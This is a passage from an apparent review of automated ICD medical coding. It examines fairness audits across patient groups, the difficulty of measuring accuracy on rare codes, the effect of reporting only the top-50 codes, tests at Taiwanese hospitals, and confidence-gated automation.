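Coders and programs often miss some of the same diagnoses because both depend on the wording of the note. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with a condition, and doctors describe it clearly for 90 patients in group A but only 60 in group B. If coders and the program both find exactly the clearly described cases, measured recall is 100% in both groups, while true recall is 90% in group A and 60% in group B, so the incomplete records hide a gap of 30 points. Pfohl and colleagues explain that nobody can detect this kind of error from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose.

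Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, describe how clinical text reflects differences in who seeks care, how doctors write about patients and which treatments they choose. These differences also affect the recorded case mix. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, that group's records show too few cases, and standardizing to the recorded mix ignores the missed diagnoses.

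Experts could re-code a random sample of notes from each group to find diagnoses that coders overlooked, but not diagnoses that no doctor made or wrote down. Using an automated tool to find the source of errors is also risky. Roy and colleagues simulated poor documentation by making 40% of the labels wrong for uninsured patients and about 4% wrong for everyone else. Their tool correctly distinguished label errors from model errors in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong input columns to examine, it identified none of 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and it gave no warning.

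The group labels can also be wrong. Anadria and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of fairness in clinical language processing and found that most did not report how patients' groups were determined. If 20% of the patients listed in a small group really belong to the comparison group, a true ten-point gap will look like eight points.

### Pooling cases and borrowing information

A pooled test measures the average gap across many codes rather than the gap for each code. Codes with fewer than ten occurrences account for about 49,000 assignments in the ICD-10 notes. In a 10% test set, a group with a 3.15% share would have about 154 of these assignments. That is enough to detect a fall in recall from 20% to 10%, which takes about 107 positives when the comparison group is very large. The test may need somewhat more positives because several of these codes can belong to the same patient.

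Researchers would ideally control for case mix by comparing patients with the same code. They could shuffle the group labels among the positives for each code, recompute the overall gap, and repeat thousands of times. If few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. But most of these rare codes have at most one test positive, so shuffling within a code changes nothing. Researchers would have to match by frequency band instead, which leaves some differences in case mix within each band. Cross-validation would help by giving the group about 1,500 positives instead of 154.

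The choice of test also affects whether a difference between groups is detected. *FairTree* (2026) simulated groups that differed in a model's average error and compared a permutation test with a fluctuation test, which checks for systematic shifts in the errors. The permutation test had almost no power to detect moderate differences, while the fluctuation test often detected them, even when the smaller group made up only 20% of 500 cases. Differences are much harder to detect when a group makes up only 3% of cases.

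The chest X-ray study *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example of how to report pooled results. It examines rare findings separately by patient group and gives the number of positives next to the share missed. Because one of its test sets has only 3 to 19 positives per rare finding, it also pools five findings, for a total of 56 positives. Even then, the interval for the share missed in the worst-served age group runs from 33% to 83% for one model. The study also reports the number of alerts, which a comparison of recall alone would leave out. Lowering the thresholds for rare findings reduced the share of missed positives from 47% to 27% but raised the number of rare findings flagged per 100 examinations from 5 to 39.

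Hierarchical models try to keep some information about individual codes. For coding, such a model could have the form

log-odds of finding a case = overall level + code effect + group effect + code-by-group effect.

The code effect accounts for the difficulty of each code, the group effect is the average gap between patient groups, and the last term lets that gap vary by code. The model shrinks this last term toward zero when there is little data.

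The earlier weighting formula for thresholds, n / (n + 20), can illustrate how that pull affects a group's recall. Suppose the program finds one of the group's four cases (25%), while recall among other patients is 70%. The group's own recall gets a weight of 4 / 24, so the combined estimate is 62.5%. If the program had found 25 of 100 cases, the combined estimate would be 32.5%. The first estimate is more stable than the raw 25%, but it comes mostly from other patients. If the program does fail in this group for this code, the method will hide the failure until more cases arrive.

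Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, estimate accuracy for small groups with a regression of this general kind. In one of their test sets, 2,689 of 5,000 patients are women, but only six are Hispanic women over 80. The regression estimates accuracy for each group using data from other groups that share an attribute, such as age, and is more accurate than measuring each group separately. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, instead model the distribution of a program's scores in each group. They check the model against held-out data and advise returning to the plain estimates if it fits worse than a simple curve drawn separately for each group. That check needs data from the group, so it is of little use for a code with two cases.

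These studies cover tasks such as predicting hospital readmission, where each patient has one outcome and there are a few dozen groups. ICD coding would have thousands of codes in every group, most with no cases, so the estimates would depend largely on assumptions about how codes resemble each other. *SureMap* (2024) adds real information by combining summary statistics from several clients who evaluate the same model on their own data. Hospitals that use the same coding software could do this without sharing patients' notes.

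### Differences between runs

Language models can also give different answers to the same note. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, and its decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs on the same input. Researchers who change only a patient's stated race or sex and count how often the output changes may mistake this variation for an effect of group membership.

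Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected rate of change between two versions of a note is the average disagreement between runs on the same version plus the square of the true effect. If a program assigns a code with a probability of 0.5 in one version and 0.4 in the other, two runs on the same version disagree 50% of the time for the first and 48% for the second, an average of 49%. Runs on different versions disagree 50% of the time, so an effect of ten percentage points raises the rate of change by only one percentage point.

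The direction of the changes is far more informative. Among 1,000 such notes, the program would assign the code to only the first version of about 300 and only the second version of about 200. If the stated race or sex had no effect, the two numbers would be about equal, so a difference of 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But effects in opposite directions on different codes could still cancel out.

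Comparing two versions of the same note suits rare codes because both versions contain the same diagnosis, so case mix cannot explain a difference in the results. Researchers could also run the program many times on the few notes they have. But the comparison only tests the effect of the words they changed. If doctors write less complete notes for one group, both versions of a note will have the same gaps, and the comparison will not show their effect.

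Small numerical differences can change the verdict of a fairness audit even when the model is the same. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeats fairness audits under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling uncertainty had already left open changed, but none of the 43 clearer verdicts did. The audits required at least 30 positives per group to compare error rates. That is a reasonable minimum for reporting a figure, but the calculation for 30 positives shows that it is too few to rule out a large gap.

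For most combinations of a rare code and a small group, none of these methods can produce enough evidence from outcomes alone. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group size was 5 and about 95% when it was 120. When a test finds no gap in a small group, the paper recommends treating the question as unresolved and examining how the program works. A hospital could count the training notes for the group's characteristic diagnoses, check whether the program can predict those codes at all, and read the notes for each case it missed.

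## What audits of patient groups have found

Three audits have compared how well coding programs work for different patient groups. Shim, Lowet and colleagues (2022), in *An exploratory data analysis*, and Jones and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers. Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?*, asked whether protecting patients' privacy during training makes a classifier less fair.

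| | Shim and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | Dadsetan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-III |
| Codes | 50 most frequent ICD-9 codes | 100 most frequent ICD-10 codes | 50 most frequent ICD-9 codes |
| Test notes | 1,729 | About 33,000 | 1,729 |
| Classifiers | MultiResCNN | ClinicalBERT, GatorTron, Clinical Longformer | PLM-ICD design with GatorTron or Meditron |
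| Groups | Sex, age, ethnicity, insurance | Sex, age, ethnicity, insurance | Sex, ethnicity |
| Significance tests | Gaps and correlations | Correlations only | None |

All three audits tested only frequent codes, so none measures fairness on rare ones. The least frequent of the 100 codes tested in MIMIC-IV appears in 2.19% of the notes, or about 7,300. The 50 codes tested in MIMIC-III average about 920 training notes each.

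### Age and insurance in MIMIC-III

Shim and colleagues retrained MultiResCNN, a 2020 classifier with per-code attention, then computed F1 for each patient's set of codes and averaged the results within each group. The average rose with every age band, from 48.2 at ages 18 to 29 to 65.0 at 90 and over. Among insurance groups, it ranged from 50.5 for the small "other" group to 62.5 for Medicare, the US public program mainly for people over 65. It was 59.7 for women and 61.4 for men. Among ethnic groups, the average was lowest for Hispanic patients (56.0) and highest for Black patients (61.7).

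These gaps were tested with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all patients by score and checks whether the ranks differ between groups by more than chance would explain. The differences by age and by insurance were significant (p < 0.001 for both). The difference between the sexes was narrowly non-significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.056), and the difference between ethnic groups was clearly non-significant (p = 0.657).

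The result for ethnicity is weak evidence of equal treatment. If the test notes have the same mix of patients as the training notes, only about 67 come from Hispanic patients and 45 from Asian patients. If the F1 scores of individual patients had a standard deviation of 25 points, the Hispanic average would be uncertain by six points either way, more than its distance from the White average of 60.8.

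The gap by insurance may largely reflect the age gap, since most Medicare patients are old and the other groups are younger. Shim and colleagues point out this overlap but did not compare patients of the same age with different insurance.

The classifier missed 46.2% of the recorded codes for the youngest adults and 34.1% for the oldest patients, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.06). But it added more wrong codes for older patients, with a false positive rate of 2.9% at ages 18 to 29 and 5.0% at ages 70 to 89 (p < 0.001). An average note lacks about 44 of the 50 codes, so these rates amount to roughly 1.3 wrong codes per patient in the younger group and 2.2 in the older one. Which age group a hospital would check first therefore depends on whether it is more worried about missed diagnoses or about billing for conditions that patients don't have.

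These error rates should be treated with some caution. The share of missed codes is 39.7% for women and 38.0% for men but 40.6% for all patients, when the overall average must fall between those for the two sexes. The results also leave out patients under 18, who account for 5.5% of the training notes and whose codes differ from the overall pattern almost as much as those of the youngest adults.

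### Age in MIMIC-IV

Jones and colleagues had about 19 times as many test notes. Their best classifier, Clinical Longformer, had these scores by age, in percent:

| Age | Exact match | Precision | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 30.9 | 44.6 | 59.2 | 49.2 | 97.0 |
| 30–49 | 21.1 | 59.5 | 66.3 | 59.0 | 96.9 |
| 50–69 | 10.7 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 96.4 |
| 70–89 | 6.9 | 78.0 | 73.1 | 60.2 | 96.3 |
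| 90 and over | 5.3 | 79.0 | 74.1 | 57.4 | 96.1 |

Micro-F1 confirms the pattern from MIMIC-III, with a gap of 15 points between the youngest and the oldest patients. Exact match reverses it, because a short list of codes is easier to get completely right and younger patients have fewer codes. AUC-ROC is also slightly higher for the youngest. (The text of the paper has this the wrong way round. It describes the youngest group as having the lowest AUC-ROC, but in the paper's own results that group has the highest or shares first place for all three classifiers.)

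The classifier ranks young patients' notes at least as well as old patients' notes, but its F1 is much lower for young patients. One likely reason is that the 100 codes are less common among the young, which lowers F1 but not AUC-ROC. Some of the 15-point F1 gap may therefore reflect young patients' better health. Recall and false positive rates for each code and age group would show how much, but the audit does not report them.

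The precision column has a further problem. Over all patients, Clinical Longformer has a precision of 70.1, a recall of 60.4 and a micro-F1 of 70.8. If all three came from the same pooled counts, F1 would lie between precision and recall, so the precision and recall here must be averages of another kind, probably over patients. Such averages can lower precision even when the predictions are correct. Suppose 25 of 100 young patients have none of the 100 codes, and the program correctly predicts none for them. All 25 count as exact matches, but each has a precision of 0/0. If the software records that as zero, the group's average precision cannot exceed 75%.

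In their audit, Jones and colleagues conclude that the classifiers do worse for Hispanic and Asian patients than for White and Black patients. But Clinical Longformer's micro-F1 barely differs between groups, at 71.0 for Hispanic, 70.8 for White and 70.5 for Asian patients. Its precision is lower for Hispanic patients (65.8) than for White patients (70.8), but this may be an effect of age, since Hispanic patients in MIMIC-IV have a median age of 52, against 63 for White patients.

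ClinicalBERT and GatorTron read only the first 512 word fragments of each note, about a quarter of an average discharge summary. Clinical Longformer reads up to 4,096. The gaps are larger for the two classifiers that see less:

| Gap in micro-F1 | ClinicalBERT | GatorTron | Clinical Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 90 and over minus 18–29 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| White minus Asian patients | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

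The classifiers differ in other ways too, so the cut-off may not be the whole explanation. But when a program leaves out most of a note, its results can differ between groups simply because their diagnoses appear in different places. A longer input would be the obvious first remedy.

Older patients may not have the advantage in other health systems. Edin and colleagues found that F1 in Danish hospitals ranged from 53% in child and adolescent psychiatry to 91% in clinical neurophysiology, which tests nerves and muscles. Geriatrics was among the specialties with consistently lower scores. They attribute this partly to coders omitting secondary diagnoses, which are common in older patients. Danish emergency departments record a median of two codes per patient, compared with 14 at the Boston hospital. The study had 270,000 test patients, enough for a detailed audit, but it reports no results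 by sex, age or ethnicity.

### The equality difference

To compare sex, age, ethnicity and insurance, Jones and colleagues used a measure called the equality difference. For each group g, they took the distance between the group's score P_g and the score P of the whole test set, and added up the distances:

Equality difference = Σ_g |P_g − P|.

Because the equality difference is a sum, it grows with the number of groups. If every group's score is two points away from the overall score, the total is 4 for two sexes and 10 for five age bands. Splitting a group also raises the total. GatorTron's equality difference for age is 17.2 in macro-F1, and the youngest band contributes 12.3 of that. If researchers split that band into ages 18 to 23 and 24 to 29, and both halves had the same score as before, the total would rise to 29.5 even though the program's predictions had not changed.

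Chance also adds to the total. Even if a program is equally good for everyone, each measured score is a little off, and these errors add up instead of canceling out because the formula ignores the sign. Five small groups will therefore seem less equal than two large ones.

Dividing by the number of groups, or simply subtracting the lowest score from the highest, gives a different picture. These are GatorTron's macro-F1 results:

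| Grouping | Groups | Equality difference | Average per group | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 5 | 17.21 | 3.44 | 11.80 |
| Sex | 2 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| Insurance | 3 | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 1.38 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Age ranks first by every method, so that finding holds. The equality difference ranks sex second, although the gap between men and women is only 0.46 points, the smallest in the table. Sex ranks this high because both groups score below the whole test set, which has a macro-F1 of 46.2, against 45.3 for men and 44.9 for women. Codes that only one sex can have would produce this result. If a code for an enlarged prostate counts as zero for women, their macro-F1 drops by a hundredth of the code's normal F1, and codes related to childbirth would do the same to men. The paper doesn't give its rule for absent codes, so this explanation is only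 probable. Whatever the cause, the equality difference can be nearly five times the gap it is meant to describe, which makes it a poor way to decide which groups need attention.

### Group size and unusual diagnoses

Both audits of ordinary classifiers examined why some groups score lower. In both, groups whose codes differed from the overall pattern had lower scores, while a group's share of the data seemed to matter little.

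Jones and colleagues used cosine distance to compare how often each of the 100 codes occurs in a group with how often it occurs overall. The distance is 0 if the codes occur in the same proportions and 1 if the two lists of frequencies have no codes in common. For Clinical Longformer, the correlation with macro-F1 was −0.97 for this distance and 0.37 for group size, which was not significant (p = 0.16). Shim and colleagues had found −0.95 for distance and 0.43 for size (p = 0.09).

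The correlation of −0.97 depends heavily on one group, patients aged 18 to 29. They are at a distance of 0.36, and no other group is beyond 0.10. The p-values in the paper fit a calculation with 16 data points, which are the 15 groups and the whole test set. Without the 18-to-29 group, the correlation weakens to about −0.77. In MIMIC-III, the correlation is still −0.92 without that group.

The 16 points are also far from independent. A 75-year-old White woman with Medicare counts five times, once in each of her four groups and once in the whole test set. The p-value of 3 in 10 billion is calculated as if the points were independent, so it greatly overstates the certainty. And 16 points are too few to dismiss group size as a factor. Even if they were independent, a measured correlation of 0.37 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.73.

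Distance from the overall pattern also does not explain some of the scores. Patients aged 30 to 49 and those aged 90 and over are almost equally far from it (0.095 and 0.092), but their micro-F1 scores are 66.3 and 74.1.

The measure that Shim and colleagues used has a different weakness because it depends on how many codes a patient has. They computed the distance between each patient's codes and the overall code frequencies, then averaged over the group. Suppose there are four codes, which 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of patients have. A patient with only the most common code is at a distance of 0.27, while a patient with the two most common codes is at 0.10. The first patient's distance is larger because they have fewer codes, not because their code is unusual. Young patients have fewer codes, which may explain part of their large distance.

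The general conclusion is still plausible. A classifier learns each code from the notes of everyone who has it, so a small group with common diagnoses benefits from other patients' notes. Patients aged 90 and over make up 3.3% of the test notes in MIMIC-IV and have the highest micro-F1 of any age group. A group whose typical diagnoses are uncommon does not get this benefit. If this is the mechanism, its effect should be strongest for rare codes, which the two audits did not examine. They also did not compare patients from different groups who have the same code, which would separate this effect from case mix.

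### Privacy and the gap between the sexes

A classifier trained on hospital notes can reveal details of those notes to someone who examines it closely. Dadsetan and colleagues tested a defense called differential privacy, which limits how much any one note can affect the result of training. If M is the training procedure, and X and X′ are two sets of notes that differ in a single note, then for every set of possible results Y,

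P(M(X) ∈ Y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ Y) + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy. In this study ε was just under 10, a loose guarantee under which adding one note could make a result up to about 21,000 times as likely. δ was one divided by the number of training notes.

The method changes how each training step updates the classifier. It calculates the adjustment from each note in a batch, shrinks any above a fixed size, averages them and adds random noise. The classifier still learns a pattern that appears in thousands of notes, because the small adjustments add up over many batches while the noise mostly cancels out. But a pattern that appears in only a few notes can disappear in the noise.

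The table shows the results for the two language models that the study built into the PLM-ICD design, in percent.

| Model and training | Micro-F1 | Recall, men | Recall, women | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, ordinary | 73.6 | 72 | 72 | 0.0 |
| GatorTron, private | 27.2 | 20 | 16 | 3.4 |
| Meditron, ordinary | 67.3 | 68 | 67 | 0.4 |
| Meditron, private | 30.8 | 37 | 34 | 3.6 |

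Privacy-preserving training widened the gap between men and women by more than three points in both models. It also made both models useless for coding, which matters far more than the wider gap to patients of either sex.

The study gives no confidence intervals or significance tests. The 1,729 test notes contain nearly 10,000 recorded codes, so a different sample of notes should shift GatorTron's gap by about 1.5 points in either direction, or somewhat more because codes on the same note are related. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the test set. Chance in training is harder to rule out because the method adds random noise and the study reports only one result per model.

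The gap may also come mostly from differences in which codes men and women receive, rather than from how the models treat women. The private version of GatorTron predicts only about 2 to 2.5 codes per patient on average, compared with 5.5 to 6 for the ordinary version. If it has learned little beyond the most common codes, and coders record those more often for men, men would have higher recall even if the model predicted each code equally well for both sexes. Comparing recall for men and women on each code would show whether this is right.

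Private training widened the F1 gap between ethnic groups in GatorTron but narrowed it in Meditron. GatorTron's scores fell from between 72 and 74 to between 22 and 29, with the lowest score for Asian patients. Meditron's fell from between 63 and 68 to between 30 and 32. Judged only by this gap, Meditron became fairer, although every group lost more than half of its F1 score.

### Tests on the full set of codes

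Two other studies cover all codes and touch on fairness. *A Novel Method to Metigate Demographic and Expert Bias in ICD Coding* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) presents a method meant to stop classifiers from predicting a diagnosis based on a patient's age or sex. In its example, a classifier predicted atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that is common in old age, for an 84-year-old woman, although coders had not recorded it. The method estimates how strongly age and sex alone suggest a code and subtracts that from the score. If age and sex alone give a code 0.60, and adding the note raises this to 0.65, the final score is 0.05.

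On all 8,921 codes in MIMIC-III, the method raised the micro-F1 of the classifier MSMN from 58.2 to 58.7. The paper presents such gains as evidence that the method reduces bias, but it reports no scores by patient group. If micro-F1 rose by one point for men and not at all for women, the overall score would also rise by about half a point, and the gap between the sexes would widen.

*Laya-IsoToken* (Wang, November 2026) reports results by group. Its program learns from notes labeled with ICD-9 codes, then assigns ICD-10 codes based on their descriptions, without any ICD-10 training notes. The test covers 13,783 stays and 26,085 diagnosis and procedure codes. Micro-F1 is 32.2 for women and 32.4 for men, which the paper calls a near-zero disparity.

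That gap is small because two larger ones offset each other. The program finds 28.4% of women's recorded codes and 29.3% of men's, but its predictions are right slightly more often for women. In obstetrics and gynecology, it finds only 15.5% of recorded codes, compared with 32.6% in general medicine. This has little effect on the average for women, because obstetrics and gynecology accounts for only 482 of their nearly 6,900 stays.

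The paper breaks its results down by sex, hospital service, note length and number of codes, but not by age, ethnicity or insurance. It also gives a separate micro-F1 of about 9 or 11, depending on the program's settings, for ICD-10 codes with fewer than ten occurrences. It does not split this score by patient group, so it gives no evidence on whether the program is fair on rare codes.

The overall comparison of women and men can't fill that gap. Codes with fewer than ten occurrences account for about 2.5% of all assignments in MIMIC-IV. If a program found 20% of them for men and none for women, but did equally well for both on all other codes, overall recall would differ by only about half a percentage point. Including every code in a test is therefore not enough if each group's results are pooled across codes.

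Language models that look codes up have done better on rare codes than older classifiers, but a limited search found no audit of how well they code for different patient groups. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* is an audit of language models on another medical task, and its 2026 review covers earlier audits. In one of these, adding a patient's demographic details changed 20.3% of the answers to medical exam questions. In another, changing the patient's sex altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions about how urgently emergency patients need care. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The results are also weak evidence about coding, where the diagnosis is usually already in the note and the program has to find the right code for it.

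The same search found no study that reports accuracy on rare codes separately for each patient group, but the data to compare women and men already exist. The test set in the *Laya-IsoToken* paper contains about 213,000 recorded codes, of which roughly 5,300, or about 2,650 for each sex, should be codes that occur fewer than ten times. If recall on these codes is near 10%, that is enough to measure the gap between women and men to within about 1.6 percentage points. Asian patients would have only about 170 of these codes, so the same test could detect only a large gap for them.

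## How studies choose and report their results

Researchers choose which codes to test, which scores to publish and which notes to leave out, and these choices determine what a reader can learn about rare codes. Many studies test only the 50 most frequent codes, which removes the long tail from the results.

### The 50 most frequent codes

Gan and colleagues sorted 25 coding studies by the results each study reports. They did not attempt a systematic review, so the counts are only a rough guide to the field.

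| Results reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Only the 50 most frequent codes | 8 |
| One or more other selections of frequent codes, but not the full set | 3 |
| Top 50 and full set, with the emphasis on the top 50 | 4 |
| Top 50 and full set, without that emphasis | 8 |
| Only the full set | 2 |

Eleven of the 25 studies therefore contain no results for the full set of codes. In MIMIC-III, the 50 most frequent codes make up 33.92% of all code occurrences. At least one of these codes appears in 93.95% of stays, but no stay has only these codes. Even with the 800 most frequent codes, only 20.48% of stays have all their codes included.

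A program that got the top 50 codes right on every note and never predicted any other code would score 100% on the top-50 test. On the full set of codes, its precision would still be 100%, but it would not code any stay completely, and its recall would be 34% and its micro-F1 51%.

Studies have good reasons to use the short list of 50 codes. Testing on it takes little computing, and many studies use the same MIMIC-III codes and notes, so their results are easy to compare. The best reason is that the usual test set has about 200 cases per code, which is enough to measure a recall near 70% to within about six percentage points for a typical code.

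With that many cases, results for single codes can be informative. Sved and Lu list the F1 of each of their 50 codes next to its number of admissions. Z87.891, a history of nicotine dependence, has an F1 of only 0.545 despite 62,803 admissions. Doctors usually write about smoking in the Social History section, which is missing from the MIMIC-IV notes, so the low score is probably due more to the data than to the classifier.

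A precise score for common codes doesn't measure how well a model predicts rare ones. Kaur, Ginige and Obst (2021) reviewed 38 studies from 2010 to 2020 in *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems*. They write that many researchers discarded the least frequent codes to raise accuracy, and that this would be unacceptable in real care because neglected rare diseases can have serious consequences.

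The choice of codes can also change which classifier looks better. In the 2018 study by Mullenbach and colleagues, a plain neural network beat their classifier with per-code attention on the top 50 codes but lost to it on the full set. Gan and colleagues rank six classifiers by macro AUC-ROC in the top-50 and full settings and describe the correlation between the two rankings as low. That seems too strong, because 12 of the 15 pairs of classifiers keep their order, the rank correlation is 0.77, and PLM-ICD comes first both times. The biggest change is that the plain network drops from fourth to last. The top-50 test is therefore a fair first guide to which classifier is better overall, but it doesn't show how well any of them handles the other codes.

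### Gan and colleagues' recommendations and recent practice

Gan and colleagues make eight recommendations, five of them about evaluation. They advise researchers not to rely on the top 50 codes alone, to report more scores that don't depend on a threshold, to report AUC-PR alongside AUC-ROC, and to evaluate the order of the codes. They also recommend reporting exact match and Jaccard scores, which allow comparison with human coders. The other three recommendations are to automate coding for a manageable subset of stays, to collect data from other kinds of care, and to use MIMIC to develop tools that suggest or audit codes.

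None of the eight recommendations includes reporting results by frequency band or with confidence intervals. This is a serious gap, because a micro-F1 for the full code set can hide poor performance on rare codes almost as well as a top-50 score does. Some recent papers have gone further. Yock and colleagues report both bands and intervals, and they cite Gan and colleagues when explaining why they selected notes by their rarest code instead of at random.

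*Beyond ICD Codes* shows why it is useful to report results by frequency band. In a test with a small language model, Cheng and colleagues found that their new notation raised micro-F1 by 2.5 to 4.1 points in four of five bands. In the fifth, which covers codes with one to ten training examples, micro-F1 rose only from 3.5 to 4.2. That band contains 11,279 of the 16,081 codes, so the notation barely helped with 70% of them. The results list the number of codes in each band but not the number of test positives, which readers need to judge how certain the small gain is.

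Cheng and colleagues average CoLa-ICD's results over ten training runs. This reduces the effect of chance in training, but every run uses the same test notes, so the uncertainty from having few examples of rare codes remains. Their paper also lists 209,326 documents for the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV, while other studies with the same 26,096 codes report about 122,000. The larger number is close to the count of ICD-9 notes in MIMIC-IV and is probably a mistake, but only a reader who knows the database would notice.

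Wang reports both AUC-PR and AUC-ROC for 6,150 ICD-9 codes. The best version of the program has a macro AUC-ROC of 97.4 but a macro AUC-PR of 36.8. Gan and colleagues recommend reporting both metrics so that readers can see this kind of gap. Studies of agents can't follow this recommendation because agents return codes without scores.

Shing and colleagues report the Jaccard score for their two coding teams, but their significance test is less helpful. They test whether describing a coding style improves a language model by pooling 1,093 patient encounters from five test sets. The pooled result hides that the description helped on outpatient notes but slightly lowered F1 on MIMIC-IV. They also treat the scores with and without the description as if they came from different patients, although comparing the two scores for each patient would detect smaller effects.

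Code order is harder to evaluate than the recommendation suggests, because the order in MIMIC is only approximate and a score for the whole sequence would partly measure noise. Checking only the main diagnosis avoids most of this problem, and researchers in Taiwan have done this with data from their own hospitals.

### Tests at other hospitals

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision*, used 136,841 discharge summaries from a medical center in Kaohsiung. Their best model, based on GPT-2, had an F1 of 0.851 on the 50 most common codes and 0.667 on all codes. They tested it on the 1,000 most recent summaries, which resembles real use because hospitals apply models to later patients. But only 1,482 of the 11,653 codes in the data occur in those summaries.

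The hospital gave the system to its coders in January 2023, and the researchers examined discharges from February to April. They started with 15,756 cases, excluded 7,541 that did not belong to Taiwan's payment groups and 5,583 with incomplete records, and kept 2,632 (16.7%). Incomplete records are probably harder to code, so the results may look better than they would across all the hospital's cases.

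F1 on these cases was 0.621. The paper's abstract compares this figure with the 0.667 for all codes, but the results section describes it as the score for the main diagnosis, which was 0.575 in the earlier test. F1 therefore either fell by 4.6 points after deployment, if the abstract is right, or rose by 4.6 points, if the results section is right.

The model matched the coders' full list in 16.5% of stays, far more often than PLM-ICD does on MIMIC. One likely reason is that the Kaohsiung training summaries average only 4.4 codes each, compared with about 16 in MIMIC-IV.

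The study offers little evidence about rare codes. It breaks the results down by the first letter of the code, and F1 is lowest for X (0.44) and Y (0.46), which cover external causes. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training data. But 19 of the 25 letters score above 0.68, and combining all 25 would give an F1 well above the 0.667 reported for complete codes, so the scores by letter can't be for complete codes. The researchers probably counted a prediction as correct if its first letter matched.

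Small categories also affect one of the study's main results. The researchers measured agreement between the model and a senior coder on the broad categories used for payment by averaging Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) over 21 categories. The average is 0.714. The category for multiple severe injuries contains only four of the 2,632 cases and has a kappa of −0.01. Without it, the average would be 0.750. The study reports no confidence interval for the average.

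Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, trained a larger language model, BioMistral, on notes from the same hospital. They then tested it on later notes from Kaohsiung and, without retraining, on notes from a second hospital in Taitung.

| Test notes | F1, all codes | F1, top 50 | Main diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaohsiung, October to December 2024 | 0.779 | 0.920 | 72.8% |
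| Taitung, 2021 and 2022 | 0.636 | 0.757 | 57.3% |

On held-out notes from the training period, F1 for all codes was 0.802. The model's score therefore fell by about two points after more than three years, and by much more when it was moved to another hospital. The score for the top 50 codes fell by 16 points between the two hospitals, so the model did not transfer well even on frequent codes. An older classifier based on the language model BERT did far worse, with its precision falling from 0.875 to 0.137. The study reports only pooled scores, not scores by code frequency, so it does not show whether performance fell more on rare codes than on common ones.

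Data collected after deployment may also be biased by the system's own suggestions. By late 2024, coders in Kaohsiung had worked with an earlier version of the system for almost two years. If they tend to accept its suggestions, the recorded codes will shift toward what such models predict, and measured accuracy will rise even if the system has not improved. Rare codes are especially vulnerable because when the system wrongly suggests a common code in place of a rare one and the coder accepts it, the error counts as a success. Having some coders work without suggestions would give a less biased reference.

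*Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* examines differences between clinical departments, but it uses the same 136,841 summaries from Kaohsiung, so it does not add data from an independent hospital.

Researchers can also measure how well coders do with the software's help. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, a 2021 study from Taiwan, eight coders worked with and without a program's suggestions. Their median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922 with the suggestions, but they were no faster, and two did slightly worse. This kind of result is more useful than the program's own F1 to a hospital that plans to keep its coders. Testing notes with rare codes separately would make it even more useful.

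### When only confident cases skip review

Full automation of hospital coding is still far off, so Gan and colleagues suggest automating only the stays that a program can handle. These are difficult to find because only about 1% of MIMIC-IV stays have codes from a single three-character category, and more than half have codes from at least six categories.

The usual approach is to accept a program's output if its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. Researchers then report coverage (the share of cases accepted) and accuracy on the accepted cases. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), which does not deal with ICD coding, accepting every answer gives 81% accuracy. With a threshold of 0.53, 62% of answers are accepted, and 95% of those are correct.

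Two older systems for coding single diagnosis phrases accepted only some of the phrases. The system in *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* (2016) accepted 79.44% of them, with an F1 of 97.43%. The system in *Automatic ICD-10 coding algorithm using an improved longest common subsequence* (2017) accepted 82.4%, with an accuracy of 80.0%. The 2017 paper recommends using the codes for accepted phrases without manual checks, although one in five would be wrong.

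Whole hospital stays are much harder. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) covers a related task, routing patient encounters, using MIMIC-IV data. The program reached 93% accuracy only when it accepted no more than 3% of encounters.

Reporting results only for accepted cases can hide poor performance on rare codes. Suppose 800 stays have only common codes and 200 have at least one rare code. A program accepts 600 of the first group and codes 570 of them correctly, but it accepts only 20 of the second group and codes 10 correctly. Its accuracy on accepted stays is 580 out of 620, or 94%. That figure doesn't show that half of the accepted stays with a rare code are coded incorrectly, or that people still have to code 90% of all stays with a rare code.

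Accepting codes one at a time, rather than all the codes for a stay together, makes omissions even harder to see, because a code the program never suggested has no confidence score to check. Almost all of the accepted codes can be correct even if the program misses a rare code in every note.

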